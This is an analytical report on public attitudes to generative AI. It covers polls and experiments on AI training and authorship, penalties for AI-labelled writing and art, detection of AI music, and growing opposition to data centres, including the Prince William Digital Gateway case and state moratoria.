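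Participants rated how far they agreed that each of four parties was an author of a picture. On a scale from −3 to +3, where 0 was neutral, the artists whose work had trained the model averaged 0.58 and the user who wrote the prompt averaged 0.51. The model itself averaged 0.03, and the company that built it averaged −0.48. When asked who should have the right to display or copy the picture, more than 60% picked the user and about half picked the artists. Only a third thought the company should have commercial rights. People could pick more than one party, and many did.

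The support for artists is mild, and the instructions may have increased it. They told everyone that the model had learned from paintings and photographs made by people, which a casual user of an image generator might not think about.

Self-interest affected some answers more than others. On a scale from 0 to 10, makers scored their own pictures 1.7 to 2.0 points higher than other people scored the same pictures. But competitors did not mark their rivals down, although doing so would have improved their own chances of a prize. They also claimed less authorship for themselves than they granted to other makers. Lima and Redmiles suggest that people may have wanted to avoid blame if a picture infringed copyright.

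Makers mostly didn't favour themselves on the questions about rights, which had no money attached. In one borderline exception, the odds that a maker would give the training artists the right to sell copies were about half the odds for people who had only judged. Sympathy for artists may weaken once people have something of their own to sell. Asking the winners to share their $25 with the artists would have tested this better, but the experiment didn't do this.

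### Four grounds for objecting

People could object because AI companies didn't ask permission, because they didn't pay, because AI competes with human artists, or because AI work has no real author. These reasons are hard to rank because the evidence for them comes from different kinds of study.

Consent gets the most support when pollsters ask about rules, as in the Australian poll on the permission rule. Creators also have reason to think companies ignore refusals. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* cites researchers who found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large collection of pictures and captions for training AI.

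The evidence on pay supports the same conclusion, since most British adults want companies to pay for what they use and half of Lima and Redmiles' participants would give the artists rights over the output. Pay may matter more to the public than consent, judging by how much the Australian focus groups liked the radio-style scheme.

Consent looks much less important when people explain their own choices as readers. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story and told half of them that ChatGPT had written it. Afterwards, 37% said they would pay more to finish a story by a human, and 62% said it made no difference. Of those who preferred a human, who could choose several reasons, 81% said human writing was more meaningful, 64% cared about writers' livelihoods and 33% had ethical or environmental concerns about AI (about 30%, 23%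 and 12% of everyone in the experiment). Consent would fall under the ethical concerns, the least common reason. This is probably because people deciding whether to finish a story are thinking about the story, whereas polls on copyright ask them what companies should be allowed to do.

Many people fear that AI will compete with artists, and the fear has some basis. In a 2026 survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, which the polling firm Ipsos ran for the music streaming service Deezer, 69% thought fully AI-generated music threatens artists' livelihoods (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*).

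*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested whether AI can compete with good writers. Graduates of top American writing programmes and several AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors. Readers then compared a human passage with an AI one without knowing which was which. When the models had only instructions and examples, readers with writing degrees strongly preferred the human passages, while general readers thought the AI ones were better written. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of individual authors, at a typical cost of $81 per author. After this, readers with writing degrees chose the AI passage for quality 58% of the time, and general readers 70% of the time.

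These were short passages, and turning raw output into a novel would take a lot of human work. But the experiment links competition to training, because the AI became a serious competitor after it was trained on the author's own books. Paying for those books would compensate the author, but the AI would still compete with them.

The belief that AI work has no real author comes up most often in psychological research. *Where does the bias begin?* cites studies in which viewers disliked AI pictures because they thought a machine lacks the emotional depth that art needs. Lima and Redmiles' participants, however, saw the person who prompted an AI picture and the artists whose work the AI learned from as its authors. They thought making one took some creativity and effort, but were neutral on whether it took skill.

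### What happens when the label says "AI"?

In 16 survey experiments with 27,491 participants, published as *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans showed people the same creative writing under different labels. People gave lower ratings when they believed AI had written a piece or helped a person write it. The average drop was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, enough to lower a score of 5 out of 7 to about 4.7. Describing the AI in more human terms didn't reliably reduce the penalty. In one experiment, an AI label lowered ratings even for competition-winning stories written by people.

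The researchers think readers penalise AI writing because they find it less authentic. Authenticity ratings statistically account for the penalty, but enjoying a story may also make readers rate it as more authentic.

Abel and Johnson found a somewhat clearer penalty. Their AI-labelled story scored 0.28 standard deviations lower on a combined measure of quality, so its average rating was at about the 39th percentile of ratings from readers who thought a human had written it. Readers marked it down most for authenticity, atmosphere and literary merit.

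The effect on pictures is also small. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a paper on Amazon reviews, cites an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower on liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when they thought AI had made them. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) summarises what appears to be the same experiment and describes all four effects as small. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites research showing that AI labels make music less appealing too.

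A newer experiment, *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), found no reliable penalty for the AI label. Participants were 254 Americans who each read one of two AI-written stories of about 200 words, labelled as human work, as AI work or not at all. Stories labelled as human work averaged 4.72 out of 7, those labelled as AI work 4.52 and unlabelled ones 4.37. With groups this small, the margin of error on the difference between the human and AI labels is about 0.44, so the result is consistent with either no penalty or one of 6.2%, and doesn't show that readers have got used to AI.

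Readers guessed that the story took about 148 minutes to write if they thought a human had written it, and 6 minutes if they thought AI had. Those who guessed longer times tended to enjoy the story more, even among readers who knew it was AI work. Readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the story when it was labelled as AI-written, but the label made no difference to readers who liked AI.

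None of these experiments told people whether the model had been trained on licensed work. They measure dislike of AI authorship, so they can't show whether readers would think better of a model whose makers had asked permission and paid. An easy test would be to tell half the readers of an AI-labelled story that the writers whose work trained the model had agreed to its use.

### Would people pay less?

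Abel and Johnson's experiment is the most useful here because it involved real money and effort. They stopped the story partway through and asked each reader how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. They then drew a price at random. Readers who had offered at least that much paid it and got the ending, so nobody could gain by understating what the ending was worth to them.

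Readers offered almost the same amount of money and work under both labels, with gaps of 0.2 cents (about 1%) and 0.04 minutes. They also spent about the same time reading under both. The sample was large enough to rule out a drop of more than 0.18 standard deviations in what people would pay.

Among the 37% who said they would pay more for human writing, those who saw the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who didn't, but offered about as much to finish it. They seem to have been wrong about their own behaviour, at least for this story.

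This result may not carry over directly to a bookshop. The readers were already partway into the story and presumably wanted to know how it ended, while an AI label on a cover might stop them from starting. Their choice was also private. The money stayed with the researchers, so refusing to pay would not have reduced an AI company's revenue, and people who buy human work to support artists had no way to do so.

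### Can people tell without a label?

Most people find it hard to recognise AI work, which limits how much their disapproval can affect what they choose. In October 2025, Ipsos played 9,000 people in eight countries two AI-generated music clips and one made by humans, in a survey for Deezer, and 97% couldn't tell the difference (Deezer, 2025). Mixmag's *97% of people "can't tell the difference" between AI and human-made music* reports that 71% were shocked by this and just over half felt uncomfortable about it.

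The test behind the 97% figure shows that AI music can pass as human in one genre, but the figure is a poor estimate of how often it does so in general. If passing meant classifying all three clips correctly, guessing would have produced a pass rate of 12.5%. Only 3% passed, so many listeners must have been misled in the same direction, unless a large number answered "don't know". The choice of music could explain this. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three clips were rock and that the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

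Chen and colleagues have better evidence, from a test a blogger gave readers in late 2024. More than 11,000 people looked at 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and said which ones a human had made. The median score was 60%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People also named a favourite picture and gave their opinion of AI art.

Among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-generated picture as their favourite, only slightly below the 52% of pictures that were AI-generated. Of those who did, 80% believed a human had made it. Among those most enthusiastic about AI art, 60% chose an AI-generated favourite, and 56% of those who did thought a human had made it. People in every group were more likely to think a human had made a picture if it was their favourite.

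Readers of one blog aren't typical of the public, and the blogger left out AI pictures with obvious faults such as malformed hands. So the test shows that people who hate AI art can love good examples of it, but they may not love an image generator's unselected output.

### What people play, make and buy

Streaming services give the clearest view of how people behave outside surveys. In the 2026 Deezer survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but Deezer's own data put the share who did have some at 57%. If the two groups were alike, at least 31% of users would have AI music without realising it. The comparison is rough, because the survey wasn't limited to Deezer's customers and one track is enough to count. The Jerusalem Post reports that an AI band called the Velvet Sundown attracted about a million monthly listeners on Spotify in 2025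 before people learned it was AI.

AI tracks rose from 34% of daily uploads to Deezer in November 2025 to more than half by July 2026, but this has made little difference to what people stream (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*). Listeners may not want AI music, but Deezer also keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations, so few people come across them.

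Image generators are different because their users know what they are using. Many of the people who made pictures during the Studio Ghibli craze may never have objected to AI training, and we can't tell from the number of pictures how many had. The craze therefore doesn't show that the public stopped caring about artists when the tool became fun.

Consumer boycotts are hard to organise when nobody can be sure which works to avoid. Some creators have instead withdrawn their own work by blocking the programs that copy web pages, putting up paywalls or taking work offline. Book buyers have to guess, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes how any title on Amazon can come under suspicion. Some online retailers have started to require labels on AI-generated books, but when Abel and Johnson wrote in January 2025, nobody had studied how the labels affect sales.

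### Are the objections sincere?

Most of the gap between what people say and what they do comes from not knowing which works are AI-made. A listener who thinks AI music harms artists, but has an AI track in a playlist without realising it, hasn't knowingly acted against that view. The 2026 Deezer survey suggests that people want to know, since 80% thought AI music should be labelled and 72% of streaming users wanted to be told when a service recommends it.

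Some people knowingly use AI while objecting to it, like the British copywriters who use it but would erase it if they could. They can consistently support a law and keep using the tool in the meantime, because one person giving up an image generator changes almost nothing for artists, while a law would bind every company.

Opinion polls are a poor guide to how much AI work will sell. Abel and Johnson's readers knew about the AI, said they valued human writing more, and still paid the same. Publishers therefore shouldn't count on readers' principles to protect human writers' incomes. Some people may tell pollsters they care about artists because it sounds good. The experiments can't rule this out, but they give little reason to believe it.

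Deezer may soon provide a better test. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) describes a switch, due before the end of 2026, that will let listeners exclude AI-generated music when they search. The switch is free to use, so low take-up would suggest that many people who disapprove of AI music don't mind hearing it. Some would never open the settings, though. Deezer could separate these listeners from those who don't mind AI music by asking a random sample to choose when they log in.

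## How fast has opposition to data centres grown?

Opinion on data centres has moved much faster than opinion on AI training. British answers to YouGov's questions about scraping shifted by no more than four points in seventeen months. In the United States, the share of registered voters who oppose a data centre near their home rose 33 points, from 42% in August 2025 to 75% in August 2026.

Those figures come from Heatmap, a climate news outlet. It had the polling firm Embold Research ask registered voters an identically worded question four times, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home*. In August 2025 voters were evenly split, with 43% in favour. Opposition rose to 51% in February 2026 and 71% in May, when support was down to 21%, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*. Over the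 year, the share who would strongly support a data centre near them fell from 13% to 4%.

Opposition rose most between February and May, by 20 points. It rose only four points from May to August, when there were fewer people left to persuade. That smaller rise is probably real too, since the margin of error on the difference is about 2.8 points.

Change Research, another American polling firm, started earlier and asked about three distances. The table uses figures from its *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*. Each cell gives the percentage in favour, then the percentage opposed. Some April figures are ranges because the firm tested two wordings.

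| Where the data centres would be | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the United States | 65 / 14 | 45 / 42 | 35–37 / 51–55 |
| In the respondent's local area | 51 / 26 | 36 / 52 | 25–26 / 65 |
| On property near the respondent's home | 37 / 40 | 23 / 64 | 17–18 / 73–74 |

Local opposition had already doubled by December 2025, before the jump that Heatmap recorded in spring. The local figures also fit between Heatmap's, with opposition at 26% in March 2025, 42% in August, 52% in December, 51% in February, 65% in April and 71% in May. But Embold Research is Change Research's nonpartisan arm, and both survey registered voters online, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated pollsters would be.

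### Do other pollsters find the same trend?

Virginia has more data centres than any other state, and its polls go back further. The share of Virginia voters who said they would be comfortable with a new data centre in their community fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in March 2026, according to Halper, Clement and colleagues in *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers, voters have turned against them*. The Washington Post and George Mason University's Schar School ran both polls. For the second, they drew 1,101 voters at random from the state's voter database and interviewed most by telephone, so the fall in support isn't just a quirk of online surveys.

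The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that opposition among American adults to new data centres in their area rose 12 points in about four months, from 49% in February and March 2026 to 61% in June and July. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* calls this the largest shift on any AI question in the two surveys. Expectations of AI's effect on the country stayed about the same.

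The news organisation POLITICO has tracked Americans' views on having a data centre within three miles of their homes. In January 2026, 37% supported this and 28% opposed it. Bordelon and Miller (2026), in *The tech industry's political maze on AI data centers*, described most voters as "blasé" and thought technology companies could still win them over. By July, support had fallen to 24% and opposition had risen to 41%. "It's rare to see political attitudes change this fast," the pollster Seb Wride said in the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026). In October, opposition reached 50%, according to POLITICO's *Poll: Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026).

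Opposition was still rising quickly in POLITICO's polls in the autumn, while its growth in Heatmap's polls had slowed by August. This may be because more than a third of POLITICO's respondents took neither side in January or July, which left more people who could still become opponents.

Polls on whether data centres are good for the country have moved less. In YouGov's surveys for The Economist, 48% thought new data centres were bad for the country in a poll that Pluribus News reported in June. By the end of August 51% did, according to YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community*. That three-point rise could easily be chance. The change is clearer in Marquette Law School's national polls, where the share who think the costs outweigh the benefits rose from 62% in January to 71% by June.

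The newest polls, taken around the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, disagree about how many voters oppose local data centres. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that NBC and CBS exit polls both found 76% of voters opposed to a data centre in their community, and that the Associated Press found about three-quarters. Two weeks later, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* put opposition at 57% and support at 35% among 1,045 likely voters. Rasmussen had found 52% opposed in July. If its July sample was about as large, the five-point rise is only slightly more than chance would explain.

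Differences in party mix can't explain the gap between 76% and 57%. Republicans were the least opposed party group in the CBS exit poll, but 62% of them were still opposed, so even a sample of only such Republicans would have shown more opposition than Rasmussen found. Undecided people can't explain the gap either, because only 8% of Rasmussen's respondents took no side. That leaves differences in the exact questions or in who agreed to answer them.

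### Why do polls from the same months differ so much?

Polls taken in mid-2026 differ even more. The table shows seven of them. The last column gives the share opposed after excluding everyone who was neutral or unsure.

| Poll | Fieldwork in 2026 | Where the data centre would be | Opposed | In favour | Opposed, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2–18 March | In your area | 71% | 27% | 72% |
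| Change Research | 3–7 April | In your local area | 65% | 25–26% | 72% |
| Milltown Partners | 10–20 May | Near your home | 34% | 38% | 47% |
| Heatmap | 15–28 May | Near where you live | 71% | 21% | 77% |
| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July | In your area | 61% | 14% | 81% |
| POLITICO | July | Within three miles | 41% | 24% | 63% |
| Public First for ITIF | 8–12 August | In your community | 46% | 26% | 64% |

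Much of the difference between the polls comes from whether they offered a neutral answer. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) gives Gallup's exact question, which offered two answers in favour and two against. Only about 2% of people gave no opinion. Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, and 25% did. Opposition was ten points higher in Gallup's poll overall, but among people who took a side, it was nine points higher in Annenberg's. Annenberg's poll was taken about four months later, so we'd expect this if opposition was growing.

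In January 2026, a quarter of American adults told Pew Research Center that they had heard nothing about data centres, and half had heard only a little. People who have heard so little will probably choose a middle answer if one is offered. We don't know how they would split if they had to pick a side, so the last column is only a rough correction.

A poll with nearly the same wording as Gallup's gives a cleaner comparison. In June, the University of Virginia's National Security Institute asked 3,200 adults about a new data centre "in your local area to support artificial intelligence", with "no opinion" as one of the possible answers. Its *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) reports that 65% were opposed and fewer than one in five were in favour. Opposition was six points lower than in Gallup's poll, but at least 76% of those who took a side were opposed.

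Naming AI in the question makes little difference. In April, Change Research used one wording that mentioned AI and another that described data centres only as places that store and process information. Opposition to building them nationally was 55% with AI in the question and 51% without it, and answers about local sites barely differed. The words "artificial intelligence" therefore probably don't explain Gallup's high figure. However, telling people that a data centre would train AI models rather than handle online banking does seem to lower support.

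**Distance** matters much more. In the Change Research table, opposition in April was about 12 points higher for the local area than for the country, and another 8 or 9 points higher for property near home. Lundry reports that Stockton University found 40% of New Jersey voters opposed data centres nationally, 52% in the state and 65% in their own town. This makes the low figures from Milltown Partners and POLITICO in the table of seven polls harder to explain, because both asked about sites close to home.

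The poll by Milltown Partners, a public affairs firm, is the outlier. Milltown's and Heatmap's polls both surveyed registered voters in the same month and asked about a data centre near home, but Heatmap found 71% opposed and Milltown 34%. Counting all of Milltown's neutral and unsure respondents as opposed would raise its figure to only 62%.

According to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), Milltown recruited its 6,872 voters from online panels and oversampled Texas, Georgia, Michigan, California and North Carolina. The standard formula gives a sample that size a margin of error of 1.2 points. Milltown reports 3, which suggests that its weights varied a lot. Embold invited Heatmap's respondents by text message. People who answer a political survey sent by text may be more engaged, and angrier, than panel members who take surveys regularly, but 37 points is a large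 gap for that to explain. Change Research, which polls online as Milltown does, got results much closer to Heatmap's.

Milltown's clients include leading AI companies, so it has a reason to prefer a milder picture of public opinion. But it also reported that 49% of people in the same poll supported a moratorium on new data centres and only 16% opposed it, which those companies would not have liked. A headline based on that question would have given a very different impression from one based on the 34%.

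The low figures in the ITIF poll and POLITICO's July poll, both run by the London polling company Public First, are easier to explain. About three in ten people in each poll took no side, and almost two-thirds of the rest were opposed. ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a Washington think tank that wants America to build more data centres, but its *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports the unfavourable result in its title.

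The safest comparisons are between polls in the same series. The Gallup and National Security Institute polls are also comparable if we allow for the extra answer option and the three months between them. The Milltown and Heatmap polls are similar enough in design that the subject of the question can't explain their disagreement.

Other comparisons are misleading because they use polls from different firms. Emerson College found 55% of Ohio voters opposed to a data centre near them in April, and a Fox News survey that Pluribus News reported in June found 65%. Fox's question was about data centres built to support AI, so the ten-point gap is not a reliable measure of how much opposition grew. The National Security Institute makes a similar comparison between its own survey, in which nearly 20% were willing to support a local data centre, and nationwide polls from six months earlier, in which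 a little less than half were. Change Research's local support figures, 36% in December and about 25% in April, give a fairer idea of how fast support fell.

### How strong is the opposition?

Americans are more opposed to data centres than to most other kinds of nearby development. In March 2026, Gallup found that 71% opposed a nearby AI data centre and 53% opposed a nearby nuclear power plant. Gallup has asked about nuclear plants in almost the same words since 2001, and opposition has never exceeded 63%. In the ITIF poll, data centres ranked last among ten kinds of development, with net support of −20. Warehouses, which can look similar from the road, had +21. If nearby land had no other viable use, 49% would rather leave it empty and 33% would rather have a data centre.

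Many opponents also feel strongly. Gallup found 48% of adults strongly opposed in March, Annenberg 44% in the summer, and Heatmap 61% of registered voters in August. Rasmussen's November figure was the lowest, at 38%, but still more than twice the 16% who strongly supported a local data centre.

The National Security Institute tried to measure how firm the opposition was by asking everyone who didn't support a local data centre what one-off tax rebate for every resident would make them say they supported it. The median answer was $10,000, rising to $50,000 in households earning over $150,000, and 22% of those asked said it would take more than $1 million. The answers were hypothetical, and people have a reason to name a high figure when they think a company may be negotiating. Some of those asked also had no opinion to begin with, so the $10,000 median doesn't measure opponents alone.

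### Who is opposed?

Democrats are more opposed than Republicans, and the gap has widened. POLITICO's January poll found that 33% of Kamala Harris's voters and 26% of Donald Trump's opposed a nearby data centre. By July, the figures were 53% and 33%, according to BTW Media. Trump voters were almost evenly split, with 34% in favour. In Virginia, the share of Democrats comfortable with a new data centre in their community fell from 72% in 2023 to 28% in 2026, a drop of 44 points, compared with 34 among all voters.

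In most other polls, more than half of Republicans are opposed as well. Annenberg found 69% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 53% of independents opposed. In the CBS exit poll, the figures were 87%, 62% and 78%. Charles Franklin, who runs the Marquette poll, told Pluribus News that data centres "don't have a partisan friend". The parties lean the same way on data centres, but they differ more than they did on AI training, where their answers were almost the same. Democrats oppose data centres in larger numbers and more intensely.

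Younger adults are more opposed to data centres than older ones, which is unusual for a new technology. Annenberg found 70% opposition among people under 30 and 57% among those 65 and over. In a Pennsylvania poll that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August, 83% of likely voters aged 18 to 29 were opposed, as were more than half of those in every older group. Heatmap says its polls consistently show the same pattern.

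Gallup is the exception. It found no meaningful difference by age in March. The age gap may have opened later, but a poll of the usual size could also have missed it. With about 1,000 respondents, fewer than 200 would be under 30, and the margin of error on a comparison with older people would be close to ten points.

Women are more strongly opposed than men, by 55% to 43% in Gallup's poll. The Common Sense's *Americans Divided On New Data Centers* (2026) reports a similar gap in an Economist/YouGov poll from late May. On whether new data centres are good or bad for the country, the net rating was −37 among women and −14 among men.

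Gallup found opposition highest in the Midwest (76%) and the South (75%), and lower in the East (68%) and the West (63%). Jones reports no meaningful difference by race, education or income, or between cities and the countryside. Single-state polls vary more, with Pluribus News listing opposition of 72% in Maine, 51% in South Dakota and 47% in both Georgia and California. Different pollsters asked these questions, so the ranking of the states isn't reliable.

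### Does living near a data centre make people more opposed?

People's opinions depend a lot on where they imagine the data centre, but only a little on whether they already live near one. Pew Research Center (2026) estimated that 38% of Americans live within five miles of a working data centre, and another 4% within five miles of a planned one. Bove (2026), in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally are fighting a losing battle*, reports that people living near data centres and those living farther away held similar views of their effects on the environment, energy costs and jobs.

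In Milltown Partners' poll, 8% of opponents knew of a data centre near their home. Bove's headline misreports this as only 8% who "actually live near one", and Axios makes the same claim. If Pew's estimate is right, several times as many probably live within five miles of one without knowing it. Most data centres look like warehouses, and nine in ten are within five miles of another, so a person can live near several without noticing any.

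Bove also reports that 8% of all Americans in the poll know for sure that there is a data centre near them. If both figures are right, opponents are no more likely than anyone else to know of one. This supports Pew's conclusion better than the headline does, because it compares opponents with everyone else.

These findings don't rule out an effect on a data centre's closest neighbours. Five miles is a long way in a city, and 87% of existing data centres are in urban areas. In Loudoun County, Virginia, Amazon has built them within 50 feet of houses. A national poll includes few people who live that close, so their views hardly affect Pew's averages. Two-thirds of planned data centres are in rural areas, where a large building is more conspicuous and people may react differently.

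In Virginia, distance from the industry seems to have made more difference to opinion in the past. Cardinal News (2026) reports that in 2023 the share of people comfortable with a data centre in their community ranged from 58% in the outer suburbs of northern Virginia, where the industry is clustered, to 79% in the west of the state. By 2026, according to Halper and colleagues, opinion had turned against data centres throughout the state, including in regions far from the cluster. Residents near the cluster may have turned against data centres first, and people elsewhere later, without one being built near them.

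### Are other countries different?

Americans are probably less willing to have data centres than people abroad, but the evidence is thin. Public First surveyed people in several countries earlier in 2026 and, according to ITIF's release, found substantially less support in the United States than elsewhere. Public First's slide deck *The opposition to data centers* (2026) calls the opposition "a uniquely American phenomenon at the moment" and attributes much of the difference to Democrats.

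That explanation fits POLITICO's American figures, in which Democrats changed their views most. But it doesn't explain why Democrats turned against data centres, since most of them in Virginia were comfortable with one in 2023. If it is right, American Republicans should also give much the same answers as people in other countries, which Public First could check with the survey it already has.

In January, more of POLITICO's American respondents supported a nearby data centre than opposed one, but by October half were opposed. Opinion in other countries could change as quickly, and a single survey from early in the year wouldn't show the change. Milltown Partners' *Behind the Backlash* (2026) describes opposition groups multiplying in Europe as well as America. Their growth doesn't show what the wider public thinks, though, because a few hundred determined residents can organise against a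 project that most people have never heard of.

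## What has the opposition stopped or changed?

Local opposition has stopped some very large data centres and delayed many others, and politicians of both parties have become much less willing to help the industry. It is harder to say whether companies will build fewer data centres as a result.

### How residents defeated the Digital Gateway

One of the best-documented fights took place in Prince William County, Virginia. Two developers, QTS and Compass Datacenters, planned a complex of 22 million square feet next to Manassas National Battlefield Park, a Civil War site. It would have had 37 buildings, according to the American Battlefield Trust, a conservation group that fought the plan. All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia's future* (2026) traces the idea to late 2020, when landowners and homeowners who hoped to sell to data centre developers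 approached members of the county board, so the dispute was partly between neighbours.

For a project like this, the county usually has to amend its comprehensive plan, which sets out the kinds of development it wants in each area, and then rezone the land so that the developer may build. The county must advertise the public hearings, which is one way residents learn of a project. Prince William's board began work on the plan amendment in July 2021 and approved it in November 2022. The rezoning hearing, in December 2023, lasted 27 hours and drew comments from hundreds of residents. The board then approved the rezonings by four votes to three, with one abstention, according to the trust's *Stop the Prince William Digital Gateway and Protect Manassas Battlefield*.

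In January 2024 the trust, a local homeowners' association and some residents filed two lawsuits arguing that the county had not given proper notice of the hearing. According to the trust, the newspaper notices appeared on 2, 5 and 9 December, which broke a state rule on how far apart they must run. A county judge declared the rezonings void in August 2025. The Virginia Court of Appeals unanimously agreed on 31 March 2026, finding that the county had violated state law and its own zoning ordinance, according to Potomac Local's *Digital Gateway Projects Halted*.

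The county board voted in April to end its appeal, and Compass dropped out too (WTOP News, *Developers drop appeal of zoning decision on Digital Gateway project*, 2026). QTS dropped its case at the state's Supreme Court on 2 July (Soisson, *QTS drops appeal, ending plans for massive Prince William County data center*, 2026). Five days later, the board unanimously rejected a different data centre plan covering nearly 2,000 acres (WTOP News, *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans*).

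The courts stopped the Digital Gateway because of faulty hearing notices, even though hundreds of people had come to the hearing. They did not decide whether data centres should be built next to a battlefield. The law firm Williams Mullen warns in *Digital Gateway in Jeopardy* (2026) that counties can lose even high-profile projects by making mistakes with public notice, timing or the availability of documents. It adds that opponents will often have standing, the legal right to sue.

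The delay probably mattered as much as the ruling. The appeals court left the amended plan in place, so the county could presumably have advertised properly and voted again. But by then, two and a half years after the first vote, the board no longer wanted to fight for the project. Over roughly the same period, the share of Virginia voters comfortable with a new data centre in their community had halved.

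### How many projects have opponents stopped?

The most quoted count of blocked or delayed projects comes from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March 2026. Data Center Watch's total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first three months of 2026, Fortune (2026) reports, and they now exist in 49 states.

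*Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*, by Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026) of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), counted only cancelled projects and found at least 88 since 2021. Cancellations rose from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025, according to a Heatmap count cited by Clark and Halsey. But Data Center Watch found nearly as many disrupted projects in one quarter as the Caltech researchers found cancelled in more than five years.

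Delays probably explain most of that gap. Data Center Watch's earlier report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, split a two-year total into $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed. If the same split held in early 2026, opponents blocked about $37 billion of projects and delayed the other $93 billion. Delayed projects may still open, and a delay could last a few weeks or several years.

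The dollar figures are also shaky. Developers announce the full cost of a site, which can take many years to build, and a large figure helps them impress officials and investors. Some proposals would never have gone ahead even without opposition. In Texas, companies have asked to connect 474 gigawatts of new demand to the grid, about 90% of it for data centres, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). That is enough for more than 350 campuses the size of Stargate's in Abilene, far more than anyone is likely to build.

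Shortages also delay projects. The research firm Sightline Climate estimated that up to half of the data centres due to open worldwide in 2026 could be late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The causes included power limits, scarce grid equipment and opposition. In February, about 11 gigawatts of the capacity due that year showed no sign of construction, which typically takes 12 to 18 months. If a project faces protests while its developer is waiting for a transformer, the delay may be recorded in a tracker as caused by the protests.

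Outsiders can't easily check these judgements, because Data Center Watch sells its project-level data. It also has a commercial reason to find a lot of opposition, although the Caltech and Heatmap figures suggest the upward trend is real.

None of these counts measures how much computing capacity the country has lost, because a company turned away from one county can try another. Clark and Halsey think the opposition hurts smaller companies looking for new sites more than large operators, which prefer to expand campuses they already have. As of February 2026, Clark and Halsey knew of no cancellations in Texas, the fastest-growing market. In May, Utah approved what Clark and colleagues call the largest data centre yet.

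### Moratoria

Most local moratoria are meant to be temporary, giving officials time to write rules, as Aton (2026) explains in *Coming to a county near you*. By August 2026, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause new data centres. Clark and colleagues counted more than 50 counties with bans in May, including 12 in Michigan and 11 in North Carolina. Almost all were short, though one in Royalton, Vermont, lasts five years. Bove's higher figure for June, more than 120 moratoria in 38 states, includes proposals.

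Both local opinion and local politics seem to matter. Clark and colleagues found similar support for a statewide ban in Texas and Michigan, yet only one Texas county had a ban. Heavily Democratic places, such as DeKalb County, Georgia, and heavily Republican ones, such as Starke County, Indiana, have passed pauses.

Maine almost became the first state with a data centre moratorium. Its legislature voted in the spring to pause construction until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill, MultiState reports. Mills said she would have signed it if it had exempted a data centre that the town of Jay had already approved at a closed paper mill.

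New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large new data centres. On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environmental agency to stop reviewing incomplete permit applications for data centres of 50 megawatts or more while officials study their effects, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). The pause lasts up to a year. It has little to stop because the state has almost no data centres, according to the Associated Press report *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first*.

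New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill in June, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). The bill would put a one-year pause on new permits for sites above 20 megawatts and create separate electricity and water rates for data centres, according to the New York State Senate. On 2 December, supporters were still pressing Hochul to sign it (Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*, 2026).

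Texas is a more telling case because companies want to build there. In November 2025, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, wanted the state to be an "epicenter of AI development". On 3 August 2026, three months before an election, he stopped new data centres from connecting to the state grid until officials had audited them. In September he also paused approval of their environmental permits, as Cobler (2026) describes in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*.

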